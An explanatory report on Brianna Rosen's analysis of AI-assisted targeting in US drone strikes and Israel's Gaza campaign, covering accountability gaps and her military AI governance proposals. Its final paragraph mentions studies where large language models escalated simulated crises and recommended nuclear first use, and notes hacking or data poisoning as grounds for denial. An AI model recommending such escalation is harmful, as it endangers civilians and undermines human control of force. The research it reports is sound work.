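# Brianna Rosen on AI targeting in war and governing military AI

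## Rosen's background and what she learned from US drone strikes (to October 2023)

Brianna Rosen is a former US national security official who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) and what rules should govern that use. She spent a decade in the US government, including posts in the Office of the Vice President and on the White House National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. In October 2026 her author page, *Brianna Rosen*, on Just Security, an online law and policy forum based at New York University School of Law, listed her as its Executive Editor. She also directs the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy at the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, and has a doctorate from Oxford.

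Rosen came to AI through her work on drones. She served at the National Security Council under President Obama, whose administration greatly expanded the use of armed drones, and afterwards wrote about the law and policy of those strikes. The publication list at ELAC, Oxford's institute for ethics, law and armed conflict, shows articles on drones from February 2021 and her first on AI in war on 3 October 2023. Much of her case about AI rests on what happened with drones, so its strength depends a good deal on how similar the two are.

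### How armed forces find, check and approve a target

Analysts collect intelligence, such as drone video, intercepted calls and reports from informants, and use it to propose a person or place as a target. Other staff check the identification, watch the site and estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. A commander, usually with legal advice, approves or refuses the strike. If it is approved, a crew carries it out, and the force then assesses the result. US doctrine calls this sequence the joint targeting cycle. Rosen describes a wider process behind US drone operations, involving several intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House.

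International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies throughout. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and spare civilians. International human rights law, which protects individuals in peace and war, permits lethal force in fewer circumstances.

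How much protection these rules give depends on how a military interprets them. In Just Security's *Tragic Mistakes*, from November 2021, Rosen argued that the US military counted people as combatants on wider grounds than the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts. Using an armed group's safehouse or travelling with its members could count as evidence of membership. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual did not then tell officers to presume that a person was a civilian when in doubt. She cited airstrikes at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, after which US Central Command could not determine conclusively whether 60 of the people it had hit were fighters or civilians. It also defended its use of three 500-pound bombs as proportional because no smaller ones were available at the time. Rosen pointed out that this is not a recognised test of proportionality.

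Software can support this process or take over its last step. An AI decision-support system analyses intelligence, suggests targets or ranks courses of action, and leaves the decision to attack to a person. A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems), the international lawyer Marta Bo (2025) notes that both can work alike up to the use of force, by matching sensor data against a stored profile. She adds that a military could convert some support systems into autonomous weapons.

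"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve a machine's output before anyone uses force. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can control AI weapons in several ways and that policymakers must distinguish between them for policy to work. The person in the loop is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

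### The lessons she took from drones

Rosen set out the analogy most plainly in a March 2024 interview, Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides* (2024). She recalled that the public debate about drones was largely about whether it was ethical to kill remotely without risking one's own forces. She thought this obscured the real problem, which was that drones made force easier to use, so the United States used it in more places and for longer, and never said when its conflict with al-Qaeda and associated groups would end. She also concluded that a precise weapon still kills civilians when the intelligence is wrong or old and the people reading it are biased.

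Three years earlier, in Just Security's *To End the Forever Wars, Rein in the Drones*, she had given figures to support her claim that drones make force easier to use. The Obama administration carried out a drone strike every 5.4 days on average, ten times the rate under Bush, and the first Trump administration carried out one every four days. These figures are consistent with her claim but don't prove it, because they don't separate the effect of the technology from changes in policy or in the number of armed groups. Some of the strikes might also have otherwise been raids or attacks by piloted aircraft. Rosen acknowledged some of this, writing that the technology was not the problem in itself and warning that pulling ground troops out of the Middle East could increase reliance on drones.

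Dickinson (2023), in *Over the Horizon Drone Strikes*, describes one way the effect could work. Drones helped US officials maintain the legal position that the country was at war while telling voters that the war was over. If she is right, part of the danger is political, because a government that sends no troops has less need to explain to the public that it is still fighting.

Rosen illustrates the lesson about precision with the strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. The military mistook Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation, for an Islamic State operative and fired on his car. Ten civilians died, seven of them children. Officials at first claimed to have hit a suicide bomber and pointed to secondary explosions. Reporters in Kabul showed that this was false, as The Intercept (2021) recounted.

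Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported that the video showed evidence of a child two minutes before launch.

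The weapon worked as intended but the target was misidentified, which is Rosen's point. She made it again in May 2023, in Just Security's *Death by Drones*, after a strike in Syria that the Pentagon said had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure. Reporters found signs that the dead man, Lotfi Hassan Misto, was a 56-year-old farmer, and officials admitted to doubts while the inquiry continued.

### The October 2023 article

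Rosen applied this to AI in Just Security's *AI and the Future of Drone Warfare*. A month earlier the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had promoted Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of autonomous weapons within 18 to 24 months. Rosen thought the larger change would be harder to see, as algorithms sifted drone feeds and other intelligence and compiled lists of targets for people to approve. A person would still authorise the use of force, but software would already have helped decide which names that person saw. Someone who sees only the finished list has little chance of telling what is missing from it or why a name is there.

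Explainability is the extent to which people can find out and state why an AI system produced a given output. Rosen expected little of it because companies keep their methods secret, systems change as they learn from new data, and no single person understands a whole system.

The number of agencies makes it worse. Suppose one agency's software flags a phone, a second agency's links the phone to a house, and a third's picks out a man at the house from drone video, each using the previous system's output. According to Rosen, the agencies were developing their own highly classified tools and not sharing the algorithms or assumptions behind them with key policymakers. An official investigating why a strike killed the wrong man would need to examine every system in the chain, and might not have access to all of them. In the Carnegie Council interview, Rosen added that errors can compound as they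 pass from one analysis to the next, and that the CIA would disclose far less about its use of AI than the Pentagon.

From there she reached accountability. If nobody can explain a mistaken killing, officials can blame the machine and nobody has to answer for it.

This was a forecast, and in places a strong one. She wrote that explaining such a death would be "impossible", but her article cited no US strike in which investigators had tried to trace an AI output and failed. Software can also log its inputs and outputs, whereas an analyst's memory keeps no such record. And agencies fail to share what they know even when no algorithm is involved. According to Justia Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021), a legal commentary on Kabul, the CIA had intelligence that should have paused the strike, and its warning about civilians probably reached the military seconds too late.

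Secret software mainly makes strikes harder to investigate afterwards. Said could question the people involved under oath about what they had believed and why. An investigator cannot do that with a model, and if the agency has since updated the model without keeping a copy, the inquiry may be unable to go further.

Rosen did not expect existing rules to be enough. The White House policy on drone strikes outside war zones was not legally binding, presidents could suspend it in secret, and it exempted many strikes in self-defence. She wrote that policy was no substitute for law, and asked states to reaffirm that human rights law applies inside armed conflict as well as outside it. By 2024 she was putting national policy first.

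### Her four recommendations

The article ends with four proposals for the US government. The broadest is a government-wide policy on AI in drone warfare, which would also bind the intelligence agencies. These agencies may find, vet and attack targets themselves, and Pentagon directives do not necessarily apply to them. The policy would not make any model easier to explain, and a president could set it aside, a weakness she had just described in the drone policy.

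She also wanted **a two-person rule** for all drone operations, modelled on the Cold War requirement that at least two authorised people be present when anyone repaired, moved or used nuclear weapons. Such a rule guards well against one reckless, malicious or exhausted person, but much less well against a mistaken belief that everyone shares. The Kabul strike directly involved 22 people, and the error still went uncorrected. Two people who look at the same screen and have the same confidence in the software behind it may make the same mistake, so the second person would need separate information or the specific job of arguing against the strike.

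**A short interval between approval and attack**, which Rosen puts at "mere seconds or minutes, not days or months", leaves less time for the target to move, surrender or be joined by his family. Rosen would also forbid drones from hunting on their own for people on a pre-approved list. But a limit on the interval wouldn't stop a commander from rushing the work before approval, which is when the misidentification in Kabul happened. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports Said's conclusion that the timeline there had made careful analysis difficult. Rosen's 2024 suggestion that militaries use the speed of AI to make time for pauses and closer review of targets fits the Kabul case better.

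The last proposal is for **regular audits**, or AI "health checks", with the results going to senior members of Congress and a redacted version to the public. Audits can find patterns that no single case reveals, such as a system flagging one group of people too often. They cannot stop a particular bad strike, and they need a reliable record of who was a combatant. Record-keeping in the drone years was discouraging. Rosen had written in Just Security that the Pentagon left even the four civilian deaths it acknowledged at Baghuz out of its annual reports to Congress. If a military records dead civilians as fighters, an audit will count the software's mistakes as successes. Bo adds that an accuracy rate from one sample of data may be a poor guide to how a system performs in new conditions, which arise constantly in war.

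### Does AI create a gap that human error does not?

War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If an officer bombs a shelter because software labelled it an arms store, the officer meant to hit an arms store, and a court may well treat the strike as an honest mistake of fact. Lawyers call this an accountability gap and disagree about how much of it is new.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) use Israel's targeting systems as their case in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*. They take the gap seriously but think courts can close it with existing doctrines. Under command responsibility, a commander is liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Scharf and Bazzy would treat a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate". Its commander would have to make sure it had been tested, monitor it, step in when it goes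 wrong and not take its recommendations on trust. They would extend these duties to developers and procurement officers.

Scharf and Bazzy's other route is accessory liability. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader, as an accessory to crimes in the village of Bogoro. He had knowingly made a significant contribution to the group that committed the crimes, though he had not committed them himself. By analogy, someone who fields a targeting system knowing that it is likely to cause unlawful strikes would share the guilt for them. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which needs no proof of fault. Adopting it would require a new treaty and an amendment to the court's statute, and some experts fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would weaken them.

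The analogies are imperfect because a commander answers for a subordinate's crime and Katanga assisted people who intended their crimes, whereas software has no intent. If every person in the chain was honestly mistaken, there may be no crime for anyone to have assisted. The scheme looks strongest where people knew a system's error rate and approved its output anyway. It is weakest in the situation that worried Rosen, an obscure error somewhere between several secret systems, because the "should have known" standard assumes that the error could have been discovered. Scharf and Bazzy concede that opaque systems make that standard hard to meet.

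Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, starts with the weaknesses of human soldiers, who are biased, frightened and tired. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law better than they do. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the sincere belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, so human soldiers already leave a gap in criminal responsibility. For Heller, a gap left by machines matters only if it is larger than that one.

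The Kabul drone strike supports his point. The Pentagon investigator, Said, found no violation of the laws of war and described an "aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The defence secretary then accepted a recommendation to punish nobody, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

In a 2025 *Harvard National Security Journal* symposium on Heller's article, Bo agreed that the gap already exists but denied that anyone has to accept it. She also thought Heller was wrong to compare machine error with human error, because the two can't be separated in decision support. People choose and label the data, software shapes what other people see, and the errors compound one another. She knew of no prosecution yet over AI-enabled targeting, but in aviation, blame had stayed with pilots even as control of the aircraft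 moved to automated systems. This points to a different risk from the one Rosen raised, that a court may blame the junior operator who happened to be nearest.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, objected that unpredictable error is built into systems based on probabilistic reasoning. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that all weapons and soldiers make errors, and that what matters is how many civilians die. He was more cautious about decision-support systems, calling it an open question whether they help or hamper their users. He argued that automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that when it is right, the danger is that a person will distrust it without reason. That is true, but it doesn't help an officer using such a system, who has to decide before finding out whether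 the machine is right.

Rosen's argument is weakest where it moves from explanation to accountability. Said was able to explain the Kabul strike in some detail, yet nobody was held accountable. A good explanation is therefore not enough to bring about accountability, though it is hard to see how anyone could assign blame fairly without one. Rosen had seen this difficulty in 2021, when she wrote that system errors were no reason to spare individuals in leadership positions.

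Hathaway and Khan go further in *“Mistakes” in War*. They find significant evidence that some of these "mistakes" are criminally culpable, and they argue that the law holds states as well as individuals responsible for preventing certain ones. State responsibility may be the more promising route where AI is involved, because a claim against a government can proceed before anyone has identified which analyst, or which agency's model, made the error.

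## AI targeting in Gaza: her argument and the evidence (December 2023 to 2024)

Four days after Rosen's article on AI and drones came out, Hamas attacked Israel. Israel responded with a bombing campaign in Gaza and said it used AI to help find targets. In December 2023, with the Palestinian death toll above 18,000, Rosen argued in Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* that this use of AI "may partially explain" the scale of civilian harm.

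Rosen argued that AI targeting leads the military to mistake more civilians for fighters. She reasoned that AI produces targets faster than analysts can, so the military can go after junior fighters whom it would once have ignored because killing them achieved little. Checking can't keep up with the number of targets, and automation bias makes the remaining checks less reliable. All of this could happen with a human in the loop, and Rosen thought a treaty on autonomous weapons probably wouldn't cover it, because the software is neither a weapon nor fully autonomous.

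Most of her figures come from the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff until January 2023, told an interviewer that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year. In the 2021 war, he said, an AI-based system produced 100 in a day, and the military attacked half of them. The IDF announced more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the new war and said that a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) was helping to produce them quickly. Rosen put the total at roughly 25,000 after just over two months, more than four times as many as in previous Gaza wars. In the March 2024 Carnegie Council interview, she misstated Kochavi's comparison, saying that Israel had used AI to generate the 50 a year, although her December article correctly gives 50 as the figure before AI.

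Even quoted correctly, the comparison exaggerates the change, because it compares a quiet year with a day of war. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation that drew on seven current and former Israeli intelligence personnel, gives strike totals for the operations of 2008, 2012, 2014 and 2021 that work out to between 100 and 190 targets a day. The first three of those operations took place before the military set up its AI-based targeting centre in 2019. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war the rate was about 430 a day, which is a large increase but far smaller than Kochavi's figures suggest.

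The same investigation complicates the second step of Rosen's argument. Intelligence sources said that the air force ran out of worthwhile targets after ten days in 2021, when the new system was already producing 100 a day. Unless the software had improved a great deal by 2023, the military must have changed its mind about what was worth bombing, and the sources describe such a change. One security official said that the military had not regularly marked the homes of junior Hamas members in the past but could now mark the home of any Hamas fighter, whatever his rank.

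Strike totals also don't show how many targets AI proposed. The Times of Israel reported early in the ground offensive that the targets centre had identified some 1,200 new targets. The military had struck more than 12,000 by then. According to Daily Alert, the military began the war with several thousand targets on file and added 150 a day. Yet the IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024) lists about 32,000 targets struck from the air in six months and only some 3,600 that the centre marked during the war. At 150 a day, the centre would have marked about 27,000 in six months. The IDF doesn't explain how it counts, so outsiders can't tell what share of the strikes began with a software suggestion.

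### The missing record of rejected targets

Rosen also doubted that the systems were accurate. Her best evidence was a 2021 report from JINSA, a US think tank, on how the IDF had trained its algorithms. The IDF had used billions of pieces of intelligence about militants' organisation, infrastructure and routines, but had kept no record of the targets its analysts examined and then ruled out.

A classifier learns the difference between two things from examples of both. Suppose many known weapons stores are ground-floor rooms that vans visit at night. A system trained only on weapons stores will learn to flag any room that fits this description, including bakeries. Examples of bakeries that analysts had examined and dismissed would have corrected this. Without such examples, the military also has little to test the system against, so it can't easily measure how often the system is wrong.

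Human Rights Watch describes one way around this, from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Engineers label a group of suspected militants, leave everyone else unlabelled, and have the software look for people who resemble the labelled group. Human Rights Watch considers this largely guesswork when applied to a whole population. That may be too harsh, since the method has respectable uses, but its results can only be as good as the initial labels. Rosen presented the missing records as a past problem, and the IDF may have started keeping them since.

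### Does the pace show that nobody checked?

Rosen inferred from the pace of the strikes that the military was probably not fully vetting each target. But the pace alone is compatible with both careful review and almost none, depending on how many people check targets and how long they spend on each. Her figures imply roughly 400 targets a day. By this report's calculation, not hers, spending an hour on each would take fifty eight-hour shifts. That may have been feasible, since the IDF said that hundreds of soldiers were working to produce targets. If a proper check takes ten hours, the same list would need 500 shifts, and the military probably fell short. At 20 seconds per target, one person could get through the list in a little over two hours.

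In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott counted 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. He found it implausible that so few people could review targets diligently at that pace. By his numbers, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. The IDF count that +972 cites is lower, at 2,687 targets in five days, and would give each lawyer about 27 minutes.

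A former military lawyer named Cox replied that not every target file needs a lawyer, and that well-trained commanders can apply the law themselves. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops inside Gaza at the start, so few of those targets can have been urgent enough to justify a shortened check. He seems right about urgency, but his figure of ten lawyers is still a guess.

### Lavender and the April 2024 reports

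When Rosen wrote her article, the public had not yet heard of Lavender. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) revealed it on 3 April 2024, relying on anonymous intelligence sources. Fortune (2024) noted that the magazine also shared their accounts with the Guardian.

By these accounts, Gospel suggests buildings as targets and Lavender suggests people. Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, and it flagged as many as 37,000 people. "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already marked and alerts operators when one of those people reaches a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does this, but not how it works. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post investigation, factors that could raise a person's Lavender score included being in a WhatsApp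 group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, and being named in Hamas files.

The most damaging claims concerned checks on Lavender's output. Early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them, according to the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted. One source spent about 20 seconds on each name, just to make sure the target was male. *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target*, by the philosopher Kozlovski (2024), quotes another of the investigation's claims, that internal checks had found Lavender right only 90 percent of the time.

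The error rate means that one in ten of the people Lavender flagged was not a member of an armed group. Kozlovski calculates this as 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. That is an estimate of how many people were wrongly listed, not how many died, because later checks may have removed some of them and the reports don't show that the military attacked everyone on the list.

The IDF rejected this account. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In June, the IDF (2024) said that an analyst must independently examine any suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

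The denial that any such system exists is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, which described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that Israel had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Three people familiar with the systems also told the Washington Post that Lavender scored individuals. The 20-second check is harder to judge. The sources were anonymous and may have known only their own units, but the IDF's statement describes what its rules require and doesn't show what analysts did in October 2023.

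On the day the investigation appeared, Rosen gave an interview for Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*. She treated the 20 seconds as a claim, but cited academic studies to argue that automation bias was "clearly at play" whether or not the claim was borne out. Those studies show a general tendency and can't show what Israeli analysts did. She also said that careful vetting was "just not being done", which was much firmer than her "likely" in December and firmer than the evidence allowed.

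She was more persuasive in arguing that the true error rate could be well above 10 percent, depending on how Israel defines a militant. If the system treats frequent moves as a sign of militancy, it will flag a great many civilians, because the war has displaced most of the population. A military can review every strike, follow its own reading of the law, and still kill people whom others would call civilians, as with the US definitions of a combatant that she had criticised in 2021.

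It isn't clear that automation bias is the right diagnosis. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* points out that officers spent 20 seconds on each name despite knowing that Lavender made mistakes. One source whom Kozlovski quotes said that they treated mistakes statistically: they might not know that the machine was right about a particular man, but the overall numbers were fine. People who think like that have accepted the machine's error rate, or their commanders have accepted it for them. That is different from trusting the machine too much, and training analysts to be more sceptical wouldn't change their acceptance of the errors.

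### Her twelve questions

Rosen ended *Unhuman Killings* with twelve questions that she wanted policymakers and the public to put to Israel. Several ask for the numbers missing from the arithmetic above. The twelve fall into four groups.

| Subject | What she asked | What has come out since |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | Which systems Israel uses and how it developed them; whether officials can explain the outputs; whether US or allied intelligence goes into them | Partly answered. The IDF described Gospel and Lavender, and Human Rights Watch and The Jerusalem Post added details of training and scoring. None of them settles the questions about explanation or allied intelligence. |
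| Review | How many targets the systems generate a day and what share the military approves; how long people spend on each; who approves them, and at what level | The IDF set out the stages of approval. Daily Alert gives 150 new targets a day, without saying how many came from AI. The only review time comes from +972's anonymous source. |
| Errors and safeguards | What prevents errors and misuse; the error rate; how Israel built in lessons about civilian harm; whether AI also estimates civilian harm, and how Israel tested it | The IDF points to its human checks. The only error rate is the anonymous 10 percent. Human Rights Watch found partial evidence on estimates of civilian harm. |
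| Afterwards | Whether Israel reviews strikes to learn from mistakes; who answers for them | The IDF says that it examines "exceptional incidents", but describes no review of the software's part in them. |

The evidence on civilian harm came from data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census and information on people's movements. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but warned that estimates from phone signals could lead commanders to think an area was nearly empty when it wasn't, particularly after Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity and people could not charge their phones.

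*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. In June 2024, the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza*, a survey of expert views, noted that the IDF had not disclosed how long its reviews took. The IDF's own explanation, last updated in October 2026, still gives no review time or error rate. The IDF has become more open in other ways. Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, from March 2026, describes the IDF's extensive use of AI in its later campaign in Iran and Lebanon, and an Israeli colonel praises digital systems in it for giving everyone the same data.

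### How far did AI cause the deaths?

Rosen named several possible explanations for the death toll other than AI and accepted that they could all be true at once. Hamas operates among civilians and has dug tunnels under their homes. Israeli officials admitted anonymously that they were hitting targets they would have passed over in less serious fighting. US intelligence assessed that nearly half of the munitions dropped were unguided, though the IDF later said a clear majority were precision-guided. In March 2024 Rosen said nobody knew the full extent to which AI was responsible for the death toll.

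Rosen cites a calculation by the Israeli scholar Yagil Levy that civilians made up 30 to 40 percent of the dead in Israel's campaigns from 2012 until the war, and more than 60 percent in this one. If AI had only sped up Israel's attacks, the total number of deaths would have risen but the civilian share would have stayed about the same. The higher share suggests that Israel was attacking different kinds of targets, accepting more civilian harm or making more mistakes.

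+972's sources mostly describe harm to civilians that commanders knowingly accepted. One said that a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" let officers strike any target if they expected to kill five civilians or fewer. In an invented example, 1,000 strikes on the homes of supposed junior fighters each kill the target and five civilians, and 100 of the targets are themselves civilians whom the software misidentified. The strikes kill 5,100 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent 100 of the strikes, but the other 900 would still kill 4,500 civilians. If anything like this happened, the last step in Rosen's chain matters less than the second. AI could have contributed to thousands of deaths without making a mistake, by finding the homes of men whom commanders were willing to kill along with their families.

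The rival explanations may be compatible, since a looser rule about civilian harm kills more people when the list of targets is longer. An analyst quoted in the NZ Herald attributes the death count to that combination. Sylvia (2025) takes a similar view in *The Israeli Military’s Use of AI in Gaza*, arguing that the same software could make a campaign more or less discriminating, depending on how much certainty the military requires before it strikes. Sylvia concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it, but concedes that no outsider has had access to the systems. Human Rights Watch is more cautious, saying that the tools "may be exacerbating the risk to civilians" and that it could not document when or where the military used them.

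The best defence of the systems comes from Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He quotes Rosen's sentence about tempo and a wider pool of targets as an example of the criticism. He replies that militaries often hit the wrong target because someone overlooked or misrouted intelligence, and that software which gathers everything known about a building makes this less likely and leaves analysts more time to think. He suggests that failing to use such a tool might sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. As for the 20 seconds, he says that reviewing Lavender's output is only one of many steps, and that soldiers are often too suspicious of machines rather than too trusting.

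Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses these systems, and he calls the reports of analysts accepting whatever the software generates "especially troubling". His argument is about what the tools can do in a military that follows its procedures. The IDF goes further and says the tools have "minimised collateral damage", but it has published nothing that would let anyone check this claim.

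Elliott thinks the two accounts are compatible. The IDF describes what its tools were for and how its process should work, while +972's sources describe what happened in the first weeks, when recommendations were treated as approvals. This reading fits most of what is known. It depends on believing the anonymous sources, which is Cox's main complaint, but the IDF's own figures confirm the great haste of the period they described.

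### Tactical pauses

Rosen proposed that when software can assemble in minutes what used to take analysts days, militaries should spend some of the time saved checking the target again, warning civilians, or looking for an alternative to bombing. She called these tactical pauses. She told the Carnegie Council that AI could reduce civilian harm in principle but probably wouldn't in practice, because that would take political will.

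Some targets require a quick decision. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* describes a squad preparing to fire a missile at Israeli troops, and a process at the target bank that took six minutes. A pause in that case could have led to soldiers' deaths. There is more time to review a strike on a junior fighter at home with his family, since he will probably be home again the next day, and the reports suggest that Israel struck many such homes. A rule could therefore exempt immediate threats and require a minimum review for everyone else. It would also need to limit how many targets each analyst may approve in a shift, or commanders could use the time saved to approve more of them. A pause mainly catches mistakes, so it does little to protect the family of a man whom the military has identified correctly, unless someone also uses the time to ask whether killing him justifies the harm to them.

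## Her proposals for governing military AI (2024), and what became of them

Rosen set out her main proposals in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* (2024), an August article for War on the Rocks, a US website on defence and foreign policy. Officials from more than 90 countries were to meet in Seoul the next month for the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), after the first in The Hague in 2023. The Biden administration was also finishing a memorandum on AI and national security. Rosen thought policymakers were about to repeat some old mistakes at the summit and in the memorandum.

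One of these mistakes was to treat military AI as a single thing, like ballistic missiles, that one set of rules could cover. Software that schedules truck repairs may use the same methods as software that ranks people as targets, but an error in the targeting software can kill a family rather than delay a truck. Rosen wanted rules for particular uses, or for groups of similar uses.

She also objected to the idea that only armed forces use military AI. Intelligence agencies sift much of the data used to choose targets. If the rules bind only the military, an agency's software may pick someone out before they apply.

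Finally, she doubted that "responsible AI" was a sufficient standard. Governments had failed for years to agree on what "responsibility" and "security" mean in cyberspace, and she expected the same with AI.

### Where existing law falls short

Rosen didn't think AI needed a new body of law. The United States, Britain and Russia say that international humanitarian law is enough to regulate lethal autonomous weapons, and she called that view "largely correct". Deliberately attacking civilians is unlawful whether an analyst or a program selected them. She worried instead about uses of AI that this law barely covers.

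Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. An AI decision-support system isn't a weapon, so a government might field one without any review. Rosen says only that the same rules would "not necessarily" apply, and a lawyer could argue that a new way of choosing targets is a method of warfare. But neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, so even if Article 36 covers these systems, it would not by itself bind the two countries whose strikes she has written about most.

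The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which is not binding, covers on paper the software that Article 36 may miss, because it includes AI that works "purely in the digital realm". It asks states to take steps such as conducting legal reviews and training users against automation bias. But it asks them to apply its principles to their "military organizations", which Rosen read as excluding the CIA and Israel's Mossad, even when they find targets for the military. Intelligence agencies also operate outside war zones, where the stricter international human rights law applies, and she feared that the looser wartime rules would become the default there too.

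The last gap is verification. AI doesn't necessarily change how a weapon looks from outside, and many systems can switch it on and off. If two identical bombs hit two houses, the rubble won't show which address came from software. Evidence from Gaza supports her point, since most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from people inside the Israeli military or from the military's own statements and presentations.

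Rosen concluded that states could easily cheat on a treaty. But they could cheat on a voluntary declaration just as easily. Compliance with national rules is easier to check because inspectors general, courts and congressional committees can sometimes demand records that no foreign government would see.

### What she wanted governments to do

Rosen wanted to start by widening the Political Declaration, which more than 50 countries had endorsed, but not China, Russia or Israel. She wanted those three to join and the text to cover all defence-related AI, including that of intelligence agencies. These aims conflict, because Israel had stayed out even though the declaration didn't cover Mossad, and covering Mossad would give it another reason to stay out.

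She also wanted governments to publish their policies on military AI, including redacted versions of classified rules on the use of force. In Just Security's *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), a podcast recorded after the summit in Seoul, she added that states could share redacted legal reviews of AI systems with allies. Publishing a rule gives outsiders a standard to compare conduct with, though it doesn't prove that anyone follows the rule. If Israel had published a minimum review time for each target, for instance, outsiders could have compared the claim that officers spent 20 seconds on a name with that minimum.

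Her most useful proposal may be that states should agree on how the law applies to concrete cases. She pointed to the Oxford Process, which did similar work on international law in cyberspace. Suppose a system rates a man as a likely fighter. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target. Must an officer read the intelligence behind the rating, or is it enough to know that the system was right in nine out of ten earlier cases? Two governments could both accept the duty to verify and still answer differently, so until they settle questions like this, an officer can't learn much from their agreement that "existing law applies".

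Rosen also wanted richer states to give others the tools and expertise to carry out the Declaration. She thought NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance were natural places to start sharing good practice. She suggested approaching China on the basis of a common interest in stability rather than shared values.

### The Seoul summit

The summit, on 9 and 10 September 2024, produced a non-binding Blueprint for Action. In Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), Rosen reported that 61 countries endorsed it and roughly 30 of the governments present did not. China declined, although it had endorsed the 2023 summit's Call to Action. Rosen was pleased that the Blueprint went beyond autonomous weapons to cover decision-support systems and intelligence work. But she was disappointed by the refusals because she found its principles so basic, and she concluded that "responsible AI"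 was still contested between democracies and authoritarian states.

For China, that explanation may be too broad. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that China objected mainly to language about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a government can refuse to sign a text over one clause even if it accepts most of the rest. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reports that the Blueprint called for "human-centric" AI. At the next summit, China promoted its own idea of "human-centered" military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Rosen could reply that this similar wording illustrates her point about vague words. But she also reported that Chinese representatives had privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI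 in Gaza, which suggests there was a basis for talks.

In the podcast she argued that the debate had concentrated on the battlefield and neglected larger strategic risks. She discussed escalation at most length. AI can shorten the time leaders have to decide, and an AI warning system may fail to distinguish a show of resolve from preparations for an attack. She cited studies in which large language models escalated simulated crises unpredictably and sometimes recommended using nuclear weapons first. A state could also deny responsibility for an attack by claiming that someone had hacked its systems or poisoned their data.

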